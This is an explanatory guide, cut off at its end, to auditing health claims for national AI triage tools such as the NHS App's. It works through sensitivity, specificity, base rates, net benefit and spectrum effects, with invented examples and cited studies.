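# How to audit health claims made for AI diagnostic tools deployed at national scale

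## What is claimed for national AI triage tools, and what it means to audit a claim

Triage means sorting people by how urgently they need care and which service should provide it. Receptionists, nurses and doctors do this work, and software now does some of it too. An artificial intelligence (AI) triage tool uses a person's description of a symptom to assign a level of urgency or to recommend an ambulance, an emergency department, a general practitioner (GP), a pharmacist, or care at home. When a government offers such a tool to a whole population, even a small error rate can affect thousands of people. Auditing a claim about the tool means asking what evidence would support the claim and whether anyone has that evidence.

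NHS England, the body that runs the National Health Service (NHS) in England, set out the English plan in early July 2026 in *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*. It expects AI triage in the NHS App to reach more than 200,000 patients within 12 months and all of the app's users by April 2028. Three in four people in England have the app, and 27% of the population use it each month, according to *The NHS App, from digital front door to lifelong companion* by Clow and Hope (2026), two members of the app's team. NHS England said the rollout followed "a successful trial" at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients. It reported that 29% fewer people queued on the phone and that patient satisfaction held steady.

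NHS England also said that the tool "makes sure patients are directed to the right care, first time". The pilot figure, a count of people waiting on the phone, measures access, meaning how easily patients get through to the practice. It doesn't measure accuracy, meaning whether the tool sent patients to the right place, which can only be checked by finding out what each patient needed. A web form that sorted nobody could shorten a phone queue, and so could a tool that told every patient to see a pharmacist.

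The figure is weak evidence even on access. The GP magazine Pulse pointed out in *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* that NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether demand moved from the phone to online requests, or whether the practice's total workload fell. The announcement gives no comparison period and no control practice. A news agency report by Newton (2026), *AI triage tool cuts GP phone queue by nearly a third*, nonetheless presented the figure to newspapers as an effect of the tool. No accuracy or safety results from the pilot appear to have come out by early December 2026.

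In September 2025 a member of parliament asked how the government would ensure that the app triaged each patient accurately. The health minister Zubir Ahmed (2025), in *NHS: Artificial Intelligence*, committed to clinical safety standards and rigorous evaluation. The following January he said that the department had not yet estimated what continuous monitoring would cost. In March 2026 Liz Clow, NHS England's director of digital products, said the work was still at an early stage of learning, with "a couple of GP practices" piloting and user research to come before trials in very small groups, according to Pulse's *'GP in your pocket' AI function necessary to meet patient demand*.

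### From a symptom to a piece of advice

In the Sussex pilot, a patient opens the app and describes a problem. The tool asks follow-up questions based on the earlier answers, sometimes requests a photo, and writes a summary. A clinician reviews the summary, and the practice then phones or texts the patient with the next step. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* describes this process and reports that the next 200,000 patients will be in London. Commercial tools may produce more than a summary. Visiba, which supplies triage software to GP practices, advertises an urgency rating on the Manchester scale (used in emergency departments), a list of possible diagnoses with probabilities, and "configurable levels of automation".

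Whether a clinician reviews each request matters to an auditor, and descriptions of the tool differ on this. In NHS England's announcement, the tool either directs patients to a service or passes information to clinicians, while Clow and Hope write that the app's triage "will include clinical review". Pulse reported that the government's 10 Year Health Plan of 2025 promised patients "instant advice". A clinician who reads every request can catch a heart attack that the software rated as routine, but may reach it too late if the low rating put it at the bottom of the pile. If no clinician reads the request, the software's advice is final. The accuracy of the tool alone is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the tool and clinician are together, and vice versa.

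Tools also differ in how they turn answers into advice. A rule-based tool follows a decision tree that its designers wrote by hand. For example, a yes to chest pain leads to a question about breathlessness, and a yes to that may lead to an ambulance. NHS 111, the national phone and online service for urgent advice, works this way (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation*). The same answers always give the same advice. Auditors can in principle read the whole tree, and a bad rule will fail every patient it applies to in the same way.

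A language model composes each question on the spot instead of following such a tree. It has learned from a very large body of text to continue any passage with likely words, so it can respond to a complaint in the patient's own phrasing, but nobody can list its paths in advance. Its advice may differ when the same pain is described in different words. It may also differ when the same description is entered twice, because many of these systems choose their words partly at random. The supplier can replace the underlying model without any change on the patient's screen. An auditor therefore has to evaluate it much like a laboratory test, by running many cases through it in several wordings, more than once, and recording the version and the date.

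Many products combine rule-based clinical logic with machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past examples. Shaw and colleagues describe such systems. A buyer cannot rely on the label "AI" to know which kind a product is. Digital Health's *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App* is about Smart Triage, made by the company Rapid Health. Yet slides on the website of BCS (2024), Britain's professional body for computing, list the same company's triage logic as customisable rules with "no machine learning", though the product may have changed since.

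### Counting right and wrong advice

To judge whether a tool was right, researchers need a reference standard, which is the best available way to determine what a patient had or needed. They can then sort every patient into one of four groups. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people use a tool and the reference standard shows that 100 of them needed urgent care.

| | Needed urgent care | Did not need urgent care | Total |
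|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flagged as urgent | 85 | 180 | 265 |
| Tool did not flag | 15 | 720 | 735 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the urgent need whom the tool flags, here 85 out of 100, or 85%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool correctly does not flag: 720 out of 900, or 80%. The 15 patients at the lower left are cases of under-triage, advice less urgent than the patient needed. The 180 at the upper right are cases of over-triage, advice more urgent than they needed. (How far a patient should trust a flag or an all-clear is a separate quantity, the predictive value, which depends on how common urgent need is among users.)

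The tool in this table gave the right answer to 805 people, so its maker could advertise "80.5% accuracy". A tool that never flagged anyone would be right for 900 people and could advertise 90%, while missing every urgent case. The 15 missed patients are 1.5% of everyone who used the tool but 15% of those who needed urgent care, and a reader who sees only "1.5% under-triage" will not guess the second number. An auditor should ask for all four counts in the table.

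Real tools sort people into more than two groups, so somebody must decide where to draw the line before filling in the boxes. If the line is at "emergency department or ambulance", sending a patient to a GP next week instead of today does not count as an error. Makers can also move the tool's threshold. Flagging more people raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, and a service may have good reasons to accept that. Shaw and colleagues note that NHS 111 may over-triage as a precaution when information is limited. Emergency departments and GPs then see the extra patients.

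Both errors appear in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a small comparison from November 2025 that used written cases. NHS 111's online checker recommended a call with a nurse for acute angle-closure glaucoma, an eye emergency that can blind within days and required immediate care at an emergency department. The versions of ChatGPT and Gemini tested triaged that case correctly but over-triaged a kidney infection. The study included only five emergencies, so it illustrates the errors but cannot rank the tools.

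The reference standard deserves as much suspicion as the tool. A systematic review from October 2026, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, included four studies, all of rule-based tools. Each study used a different standard: a nurse's triage assessment, a doctor's triage, a telephone nurse's triage, or the care patients used in the next 48 hours. A score of 85% against one of these standards therefore doesn't mean the same thing as 85% against another. Later use of care is an unreliable standard because a patient whom the tool wrongly reassures may stay at home and never be counted as a missed case. When the standard is a clinician's decision, the tool is marked right for repeating the clinician's mistakes and wrong for avoiding them.

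### Putting a claim in testable form

Reviewers of clinical studies usually define their question by population, intervention, comparator, outcomes, timing and setting, as *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (2026) does in its review of triage in emergency and acute care. For a public claim about a triage tool, five questions establish most of the same details: which version of the tool the claim covers, who uses it, what it is compared with, which outcome it is judged by, and how uncertain the result is.

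An audit first identifies the version of the tool behind a claim, because many tools could be the one meant. A regional report from NHS England (2025) drew on a list of 54 AI tools from 46 suppliers that were marketing to primary care. According to NHS England's *NHS App integrated live partners and services*, eleven online consultation products worked inside the NHS App in June 2026. The July announcement did not name the product used in the Sussex pilot. The University of Oxford reports that a publicly funded study of Visiba's tool is running at the same practice until August 2027, but that does not establish that NHS England's 29% figure came from Visiba's tool. Even a product name would not identify the version, because suppliers update their models and practices configure them differently.

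Under the NHS (2021) eligibility rule, "all app users" means people aged 13 or over who are registered with a GP surgery in England. The pilot included only patients of one rural practice who chose to use the app. In a Health Foundation survey reported by Pulse, 49% of respondents said they would use the new feature. Those who do may well differ in age and health from those who keep phoning.

A claim that a tool makes something "fewer", "faster" or "safer" needs a stated comparison. The phone queue might have been 29% shorter than in the month before, or than in the same month a year earlier, when more people had flu. The fairest comparison for a triage tool is usually the triage that patients would otherwise have had over the same months. Shaw and colleagues write that how the tools' errors compare with those of human triage "merits further research", so a tool with an alarming miss rate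 might or might not be an improvement on a busy receptionist.

The outcome has to be something two people could count and agree on. "The right care" doesn't meet that standard until someone specifies who judges whether the care was right and what information they may use.

The uncertainty in a sensitivity estimate depends on how many urgent cases a study contains, which may be far fewer than the number of people in it. In the invented example, the tool identified 85 of 100 urgent cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) of about 77% to 91%. The interval for specificity is narrower, about 77% to 83%, because it is based on 900 non-urgent cases. A company can recruit thousands of patients with coughs and sore throats and still learn very little about how well its tool detects sepsis.

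Put together, "the right care, first time" might become:

> Version X of the tool rates new health queries sent through the NHS App by people aged 13 or over at 40 named London practices between January and June 2027. Before any clinician sees the requests, it flags at least 95% of the people who needed care the same day or sooner, with a 95% confidence interval entirely above 90%. It flags no more than 25% of everyone else. Two GPs decide what each patient needed, using the medical record and seven days of follow-up but without seeing the tool's rating. Usual triage staff rate the same requests, and the tool misses at most 2 percentage points more of the urgent ones than they do.

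The numbers here are placeholders, and choosing real ones is partly a moral decision about how many missed emergencies to accept for a shorter queue. But the claim can now be tested and found false. An observed sensitivity of 95% is strong evidence that the true figure is above 90% only if the sample includes at least about 150 urgent cases, which means some 1,500 requests if one in ten is urgent. Comparing the tool with staff would take many more, because a difference of two percentage points is hard to distinguish from chance.

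*AI triage in general practice*, a registered British study of an add-on that picks urgent requests out of online forms, lists separate questions about accuracy, delays, fairness, workload and value for money. *'AI Triage Impact' Statistical Analysis Plan* (2024) sets out the methods for analysing the data. A dated plan makes it harder for researchers to choose the most flattering outcome afterwards.

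### Which study can support which claim

Claims about triage tools tend to shift from one kind to another, such as from agreement with clinicians to safety. *Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence vs General Practitioners Decision-Making in Same-Day Appointments Triage*, a preprint on Visiba Triage, compares the tool's urgency ratings with GPs' ratings for 649 patients who asked for same-day appointments in the first half of 2024. The two matched in 83.7% of cases across eight levels of urgency. The researchers concluded that AI triage offers "a safe, scalable solution", though they had measured the tool's agreement with GPs.

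Some of that agreement would have arisen by chance. The researchers also reported Cohen's kappa, which allows for this, and found it to be 0.69. Kappa = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement that chance alone would produce. With *p* at 0.837, and assuming they used the standard unweighted form, *e* is about 0.47. If the eight levels were equally common, *e* would be only 0.125, so most patients must have fallen into a few of the levels, and the levels that matter most for safety may have held very few people.

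More reassuringly, GPs in the same preprint reclassified none of the tool's non-urgent cases as emergencies. The true rate could still be above zero. When no events are observed, a rule of thumb puts the upper end of the 95% interval at 3 divided by the number of cases. Even if the tool had deemed all 649 patients non-urgent, which it did not, the true rate could be as high as 0.46%. At that rate, 200,000 people deemed non-urgent would include about 900 emergencies.

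"Safe" can also have a technical meaning that few readers would expect. *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* (2020), a study of the triage system made by the company Babylon, counted a recommendation as safe if it was at least as urgent as the minimum that a judge had set for the written case. Babylon's system scored 97.0% and the doctors 93.1%. This definition does not penalize over-triage, so a program that sent every user to hospital by ambulance would score 100%. The researchers also reported the share of recommendations within the judge's acceptable range, and on that measure the system's lead disappeared (90.0% against 90.5%).

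The table matches five types of claim to the kind of study that could support each.

| Type of claim | Typical wording | Study that could support it | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The tool sends patients to the right service | Researchers apply one reference standard to an unbroken series of real users, without knowing the tool's output, and report sensitivity and specificity with intervals | Whether patients follow the advice |
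| Agreement with clinicians | The tool matches GPs' decisions | Several clinicians rate the same requests without seeing the tool's rating; the study also reports how often they agree with each other | Whether the clinicians were right |
| Safety | The tool does not miss emergencies | Researchers follow up all users, including those whom the tool steered away from care, with enough true emergencies to put a ceiling on the miss rate; monitoring continues after release | Whether over-triage delays care for others |
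| Workload | Queues shorten, or staff save time | Practices with the tool and similar practices without it, over the same months and preferably chosen at random, count all contacts by phone, online and in person | Whether the people in most need got the appointments |
| Patient outcome | Fewer patients come to harm through delay | A randomised trial assigns patients or practices to the tool or to usual triage and compares time to treatment, complications, admissions or deaths | Whether a later version, or another population, would do as well |

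Having an independent evaluation does not change the row a claim belongs in. An evaluation is independent if neither the tool's maker nor the body promoting it controls its design, data, analysis or publication. The Groves Medical Centre in New Malden, on the edge of London, introduced Rapid Health's tool in 2023. *AI-powered triage boosts patient access* (Griffiths, 2024) reports that an independent evaluation with NHS funding found that waits for pre-bookable appointments fell from 11 days to three. The evaluation's independence gives a reader more reason to believe that waits fell, but no reason to believe that the tool recognised the patients who should not have waited at all.

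## How base rates change what a result means

Researchers calculate sensitivity and specificity from people whose need they have already established. A patient who has just read "you can manage this at home" has only the result, so they need the predictive value, which is the probability that the result is correct. It depends on both the tool and the base rate, the share of users who have the urgent need. A supplier can quote one sensitivity and one specificity for a tool, but its predictive values will differ between services with different base rates.

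### A million contacts

Suppose a national service handles a million contacts, 1% of them emergencies, and its tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. These figures are invented, but the volume is realistic. *Clinician-led secondary triage in England’s urgent care delivery* reports that NHS 111 takes more than 50,000 calls a day, so it reaches a million in about 20 days.

| | Emergency | Not an emergency | Total |
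|---|---|---|---|
| Tool raised an alarm | 9,000 | 99,000 | 108,000 |
| Tool reassured | 1,000 | 891,000 | 892,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, is 9,000 out of 108,000, or 8.3%. Eleven in twelve alarms are false because non-emergencies outnumber emergencies 99 to 1, even though the tool raises a false alarm for only one non-emergency in ten. The negative predictive value, the share of reassurances that are correct, is 891,000 out of 892,000, or 99.9%, but the tool still reassured 1,000 people who were having an emergency.

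The same steps work for any base rate. Write *Se* for sensitivity, *Sp* for specificity and *p* for the base rate. True alarms make up *Se* × *p* of all contacts, and false alarms make up (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*). Dividing the right answers of each kind by all the answers of that kind gives:

PPV = (*Se* × *p*) / (*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*))

NPV = (*Sp* × (1 − *p*)) / ((1 − *Se*) × *p* + *Sp* × (1 − *p*))

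Altman and Bland (1994), in *Statistics Notes*, applied these formulas to a liver scan. In the original study, 75% of patients had abnormal livers, and an abnormal scan was right 88% of the time. In a clinic where 25% of patients had abnormal livers, an abnormal scan would be right 45% of the time, given the same sensitivity and specificity.

Whether 1% is a fair guess for a triage service depends on who uses the service and what counts as an emergency. Fewer than 1% of children assessed in primary care have a serious illness, according to *Diagnosing serious infections in acutely ill children in ambulatory care*. *Sentinel monitoring of activity of out-of-hours services in Norway in 2007* classed more than 75% of contacts as non-urgent and cites an English study that classed 5% as urgent. At a base rate of 5%, the example tool's alarms would be right 32% of the time instead of 8.3%. An auditor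 therefore needs the base rate for the service in question, based on the same definition of an emergency as the accuracy study.

Even a rule that catches every case can produce mostly false alarms when the illness is rare. *Should all acutely ill children in primary care be tested* describes a rule for spotting serious infections in children that had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 81%. The rule flags about 20% of acutely ill children as higher risk. If 1% of the children have a serious infection, only about one in 20 of those flagged has one.

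### Why 99% can mean nothing

A program that tells everybody to stay at home would have been 90% accurate on the 1,000 users in the earlier example. On these million contacts it is 99% accurate, compared with 90% for the tool in the table. Its negative predictive value is also 99%, because 99% of the people it tells to stay at home have no emergency. Yet it misses all 10,000 emergencies, so neither figure alone is evidence that a tool is safe.

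A test that is no better than tossing a coin can still have a high negative predictive value when few patients are ill. Eisenberg (1995), in *Accuracy and predictive values in clinical decisionmaking*, pointed out that a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 50% has a negative predictive value of 90% when one patient in ten is ill. At a base rate of 1%, that value rises to 99%.

A fairer reading compares the negative predictive value with the chance that a contact was not an emergency before anyone used the tool. In the example, that chance was already 99% for a contact picked at random, and a negative result raises it to 99.9%. The tool has therefore contributed a fall in the chance of an emergency from 1 in 100 to 1 in 892.

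Eisenberg proposed stating the base rate next to every accuracy figure and predictive value, or giving a table of these figures over a range of base rates. The table is more useful for a product sold to many services, and anyone who has the sensitivity and specificity can produce it in minutes.

### The same answer in an emergency department

Suppose an emergency department installs the tool at its front door, and 20% of the people arriving there have an emergency. Out of a million arrivals, 200,000 are emergencies. The tool catches 180,000 and misses 20,000, and it correctly reassures 720,000 of the other 800,000. An alarm is now right 69% of the time. A reassurance is right 97.3% of the time, so one reassured patient in 37 is having an emergency. The patient reads the same words as the app user but is about 24 times as likely to be in danger. (This assumes that sensitivity and specificity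 stay the same when the patients change, and often they do not.)

Likelihood ratios make this kind of move between settings easier. The likelihood ratio of a result is how many times more likely that result is in people with the condition than in people without it. For an alarm it is *Se* / (1 − *Sp*), here 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. For a reassurance it is (1 − *Se*) / *Sp*, here 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth. Dividing the PPV by its complement gives the odds of an emergency after an alarm, and the formula simplifies to:

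odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. A positive result multiplies the starting odds by 9, giving 1 to 11, or a probability of 1 in 12, the same 8.3% as before. A negative result divides the starting odds by 9, giving 1 to 891. In the emergency department the starting odds are 1 to 4, so a negative result lowers them to 1 to 36, or one patient in 37.

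Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, give the usual guide that, in most circumstances, a ratio above 10 is strong evidence for a diagnosis and one below 0.1 is strong evidence against it. The example tool falls just short of both thresholds. Even strong evidence can leave a diagnosis unlikely when the disease is rare. *Evaluation of the comparative accuracy of the complement fixation test, Western blot* compares blood tests for glanders, a bacterial disease of horses. A positive result on the best of them was 217 times more likely in infected animals than in healthy ones. About 18% of its positive results are correct if one animal in a thousand is infected, compared with 87% if 3% are infected.

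Likelihood ratios also suit tools that give more than two levels of advice, since each level has its own ratio. Deeks and Altman show this with smoking history as a test for obstructive airway disease. The ratio was about 20 for the heaviest smokers and 1.01 for the next group, which means that being in the second group gave almost no information about whether someone had the disease. An auditor could ask for the ratios for "ambulance", "GP today", "pharmacist" and "home". One of those levels might barely separate the people who need urgent care from those who don't.

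### Where to set the alarm

Changing a tool's threshold trades missed emergencies against extra work for other services. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a measure used to decide which men need a prostate biopsy. Of 2,162 men, 499 had significant cancer. A low cut-off missed 10 of these cancers and would have sent 1,400 men without significant cancer for a biopsy. A higher cut-off reduced sensitivity from 98% to 72% and raised specificity from 16% to 57%, which works out at roughly 140 missed cancers and 715 unnecessary biopsies.

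Neither cut-off is correct in itself. Somebody has to say how many unnecessary biopsies are worth one cancer found, and net benefit is a way of putting that judgement into the calculation. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, define it as:

net benefit = *Se* × *p* − (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*) × *w*

Here *w* is the harm of one false alarm as a fraction of the benefit of catching one real case. It comes from the lowest risk at which a person would still want action. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains that if a man would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer but not below, he regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. His *w* is therefore one quarter.

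The next table applies the formula to the million contacts, comparing three invented settings of the same tool with two policies that need no tool. The last three columns give net benefit in emergencies found per million contacts, after deducting the weighted false alarms.

| Setting (sensitivity, specificity) | Missed emergencies | False alarms | A miss is as bad as 20 false alarms | As bad as 100 | As bad as 500 |
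|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (75%, 97%) | 2,500 | 29,700 | 6,015 | 7,203 | 7,441 |
| Middle (90%, 90%) | 1,000 | 99,000 | 4,050 | 8,010 | 8,802 |
| Cautious (97%, 75%) | 300 | 247,500 | −2,675 | 7,225 | 9,205 |
| Treat everyone as an emergency | 0 | 990,000 | −39,500 | 100 | 8,020 |
| Reassure everyone | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program that reassures everyone scored 99% for accuracy but scores zero on this measure. Each of the three weightings favours a different threshold, so a service that has fixed its threshold has also chosen how much weight to give a missed emergency, whether or not it has published that weight.

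At a base rate of 1%, the middle setting beats both no-tool policies if a missed emergency is considered between 11 and 891 times as bad as a false alarm. In the emergency department, where the base rate is 20%, the upper limit falls to 36. A hospital that considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm would therefore do better to have a clinician assess everyone than to let this tool send people away, even though the tool helps the general population by the same standard.

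Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that thresholds should rest on medical grounds, not on whatever maximises a statistic. Reasonable people will still choose different thresholds. For a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds for advanced surgery from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a missed cancer counts as 19 times as bad as unnecessary surgery, and at 40%, only one and a half times. It is therefore sensible to calculate net benefit across the whole range and check whether the tool does better than the alternatives at every threshold.

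The same researchers object to fixed minimums such as "at least 90% sensitivity", because a minimum ignores the false alarms needed to reach it. However, *How well do clinical prediction rules perform in identifying serious infections* uses a 90% minimum for ruling out serious infection in places where up to 20% of children have one. For a public audit, a minimum has the advantage that anyone can check it. But the cautious setting in the table would pass a 95% minimum while raising 247,500 false alarms, so a minimum also needs a limit on false alarms.

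Net benefit counts every false alarm as equally harmful, which is a weakness when the numbers get this large. At NHS 111's volume, 99,000 false alarms would arrive at almost 5,000 a day. Once emergency departments are full, each additional false alarm probably does more harm than the last, because real emergencies wait longer. Staff in Australia already describe something like this. In interviews for *The place of digital triage in a complex healthcare system*, people at Healthdirect, the national advice service, conceded that its symptom checker and helpline "err on the side of caution", and one clinician complained that all roads lead to the emergency department. Interviews can't establish how often the advice was too cautious, but these suggest that the burden of that caution falls on emergency departments.

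### How many emergencies a study needs

All of these calculations use a sensitivity figure, whose precision depends on the number of emergencies in the study. Suppose a tool misses none of the *n* emergencies in a study. If its true miss rate were *m*, the chance of missing none would be (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *m* gives the highest miss rate still reasonably compatible with the result. For *n* above 30, the answer is close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the "rule of three", and the earlier ceiling for Visiba's tool is based on it.

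In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) used the rule to caution surgeons who reported keyhole operations without major injury to a blood vessel. Their results were compatible with injury rates from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

If a triage tool misses none of 300 emergencies, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 1%. When 1% of contacts are emergencies, researchers need about 30,000 consecutive contacts to collect 300 emergencies. At that base rate, a tool with a 1% miss rate would miss 100 emergencies in every million contacts. A single miss among the 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%, so researchers who hope to show a rate below 1% should plan to collect more than 300 emergencies.

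A small study can show perfect sensitivity even if the tool would miss many emergencies in wider use. In one study of real patients, a tool caught all ten emergencies, an observed sensitivity of 100%, but the usual two-sided 95% confidence interval extends down to 69%. (The rule of three uses a one-sided limit, which would be 74% here.) At 69% sensitivity, the tool would miss 3,100 of the 10,000 emergencies in the example.

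The requirement is larger when the claim is about a particular illness. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists apply the rule of three separately to subgroups such as age bands. A triage study can do the same for each illness. If 15 of the 300 emergencies were sepsis and the tool caught them all, its miss rate for sepsis could still be as high as 18%.

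Collecting 30,000 contacts is feasible in a national service. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) analysed 98,946 English calls from routine records, using patients' emergency department visits and hospital admissions over the next 24 hours as the standard. It is harder to find out what each person needed, especially people the tool reassured. At the example's rates, a random sample of 10,000 reassured people would contain about 11 missed emergencies. Researchers could instead recruit in an emergency department, where a base rate of 20% would yield 300 emergencies from 1,500 patients, but those patients may be easier or harder to triage than people using an app at home.

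### An even split of cases

Written cases remove the recruitment problem, because researchers can include as many emergencies as they like, but the resulting accuracy depends on the mix they choose. For *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases, 25 of them emergencies. On 15 August 2026 they entered each case three times, in Chinese, into six AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Two urologists sorted the 900 replies into immediate emergency care, a routine appointment or observation at home, and a third expert settled disagreements. The models matched the reference standard in 802 replies (89%).

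The researchers point out that a rule of always sending the patient to the emergency department would have scored 50% on these cases. If only 1% of cases were emergencies, the same rule would score 1%. The results imply that the models were right in 444 of 450 replies to emergencies (98.7%) and in 358 of 450 replies to the other cases (79.6%). At those rates, their overall accuracy would also change, to about 80%, if 1% of cases were emergencies. It would be lower still if most of the other callers needed only to stay at home, because the models did worst on those cases, with individual models recognising between 52% and 88% of them.

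Predictive value falls much further than accuracy as emergencies become rarer. GPT-5.6 Sol recommended the emergency department for every emergency and for 4% of the cases that didn't need it. In the study, 96% of its emergency recommendations were right. With the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 20% would be right in a population where 1% of cases are emergencies.

The 900 replies also make the evidence on missed emergencies look larger than it is, because there were only 25 different emergencies. Asking a model about the same case three times tests its consistency more than the range of emergencies it can recognize. A model that caught all 25 could still miss up to 11% of similar cases. Claude Opus 4.8 recommended less than emergency care at least once for three of the 25. In one of those cases, it suggested a routine visit "today or tomorrow" for a 58-year-old with diabetes,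 a mild fever, and numbness and swelling between the genitals and anus. These can be early signs of a flesh-destroying infection.

Some replies that counted as correct for triage accuracy were also dangerous. Kimi 3.0 and DeepSeek V4 rightly recommended emergency care for a patient whose foreskin had been trapped behind the swollen head of the penis for four hours, but then gave detailed instructions for forcing it back at home. Both urologists judged the instructions unsafe because failed attempts could delay treatment.

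## Why accuracy in a study may not hold across a country

The earlier comparison between the app and the emergency department changed the base rate but kept the tool's sensitivity and specificity fixed. Textbook examples usually do the same. Monaghan and colleagues advise readers to treat the two figures as "inherently stable", though they add in brackets that study design and population can shift them in practice. The shift can be large enough to invalidate a national claim. A tool's sensitivity is an average over the sick people in a study, and its specificity is an average over the people who were not sick, so both can change when the tool is used on a different mix of people.

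### Florid cases and early ones

Suppose a tool catches 95% of florid cases, in which the patient has strong textbook symptoms, but only 50% of early ones. In a hospital study where 80% of the sick patients are florid cases, its sensitivity is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%. Among app users, who may seek advice within hours of the first symptom, perhaps 30% of the sick are florid cases, so the same tool's sensitivity is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 50% = 63.5%. With 10,000 emergencies in a million contacts, a service that relied on the hospital figure would expect to miss 1,400 emergencies but would miss 3,650.

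In 1978, the physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein observed that a study with too narrow a range of patients, sick or well, could misrepresent how a test performs in practice. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (2016), Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin prefer "spectrum effect" to the older "spectrum bias" because tests naturally perform differently in different groups. The effect becomes a bias when someone claims that accuracy measured in one mix of patients holds for a different mix.

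Specificity also depends on what the people without the disease have instead. A tool designed to detect heart attacks will rarely flag a sprained ankle, but it may often flag heartburn. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a blood test for heart failure whose result can also be high in people with kidney failure.

A test developed in a high-risk group usually has lower sensitivity and higher specificity in a low-risk one, as Usher-Smith and colleagues showed with a simulation. Each simulated person has a true value of some trait, such as blood glucose, and has the disease if that value is above a fixed threshold. The test measures the trait with some error, so it mostly misclassifies people close to the threshold. In a low-risk population, the test misses many of the people with the disease because most of them are only just above the threshold. It seldom flags healthy people, since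 most are far below it. Across the simulated populations, sensitivity and specificity varied by 30% and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold.

An emergency department tool released to a whole population is therefore likely to miss a larger share of emergencies and raise false alarms for a smaller share of everyone else. Real tests follow this pattern less consistently than simulated ones. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of other studies), about a third of which showed a statistically significant link between accuracy and prevalence, or how common the disease was. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each point that prevalence rose, which would mean a fall of roughly 2 to 10 points between a prevalence of 1% and one of 20%. Sensitivity also tends to be higher where a condition is more common. This pattern holds across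 thousands of published studies but didn't appear consistently in smaller collections.

Prevalence alone doesn't cause these changes. Researchers calculate sensitivity only among the sick, so adding healthy people to a study can't alter it. A different prevalence suggests that the sick people may be different too, but they can also differ when prevalence is similar. Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009), in *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, compared patients with indigestion in Portugal and Mozambique. Pathologists looked under a microscope for *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, with a DNA test as the reference standard. The infection was about equally common in the two groups (98% and 93%), but the microscope method found 100 of 104 infections in Portugal (96%) and 63 of 95 in Mozambique (66%).

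The same experienced pathologists examined both sets of samples, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the gap. The Mozambican patients more often had light infections, with fewer bacteria to see. Laboratories prepared the two countries' samples for the DNA test differently, but Lunet and colleagues argue that if the test missed infections in Mozambique, the true gap would be wider than the measured one. An auditor who had checked only that the base rates matched would have expected the Portuguese figure to hold in Mozambique.

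### When the difference misleads

*A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) defines bias more narrowly. It calls any difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups a spectrum effect. This effect leads to a spectrum bias if the likelihood ratios also differ, because a doctor who applies the overall figures will then give some patients the wrong probability of disease.

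The data came from 1,781 French women who had a cervical smear test. Every woman also had a colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification, with a biopsy if anything looked abnormal. Some had come for routine screening, and others to a referral clinic because an earlier smear was abnormal.

| | Routine screening | Referral clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the group | 1,320 | 461 |
| Share with precancerous changes or cancer | 5% | 62% |
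| Sensitivity | 70% | 93% |
| Specificity | 94% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive smear | 12.3 | 2.3 |
| Likelihood ratio of a negative smear | 0.32 | 0.12 |

A screening programme that used the clinic's figures would expect to miss 7% of the women with disease but would actually miss 30%. It would also underestimate how often positive results are correct. If 5% of the women screened have disease, the clinic's figures imply that 11% of positive smears are correct, while the screening figures imply 38%.

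Part of the gap arose because the people reading the slides knew each woman's history. When pathologists reread the slides without this information, specificity in the referral clinic was 77% instead of 60%. After Elie and Coste adjusted for the women's other characteristics, the setting no longer had a detectable effect on the likelihood ratios.

The distinction between an effect and a bias is not sharp. For a test with two possible results, the two likelihood ratios together determine sensitivity and specificity, so if either of these changes, at least one ratio must change too. An effect without a bias can therefore only mean that the ratios changed too little to matter or too little for the study to detect. Elie and Coste reported such a result for age in the routine readings. A triage service should care about sensitivity in any case, because it determines how many emergencies the tool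 misses.

### Choosing the sick and the well separately

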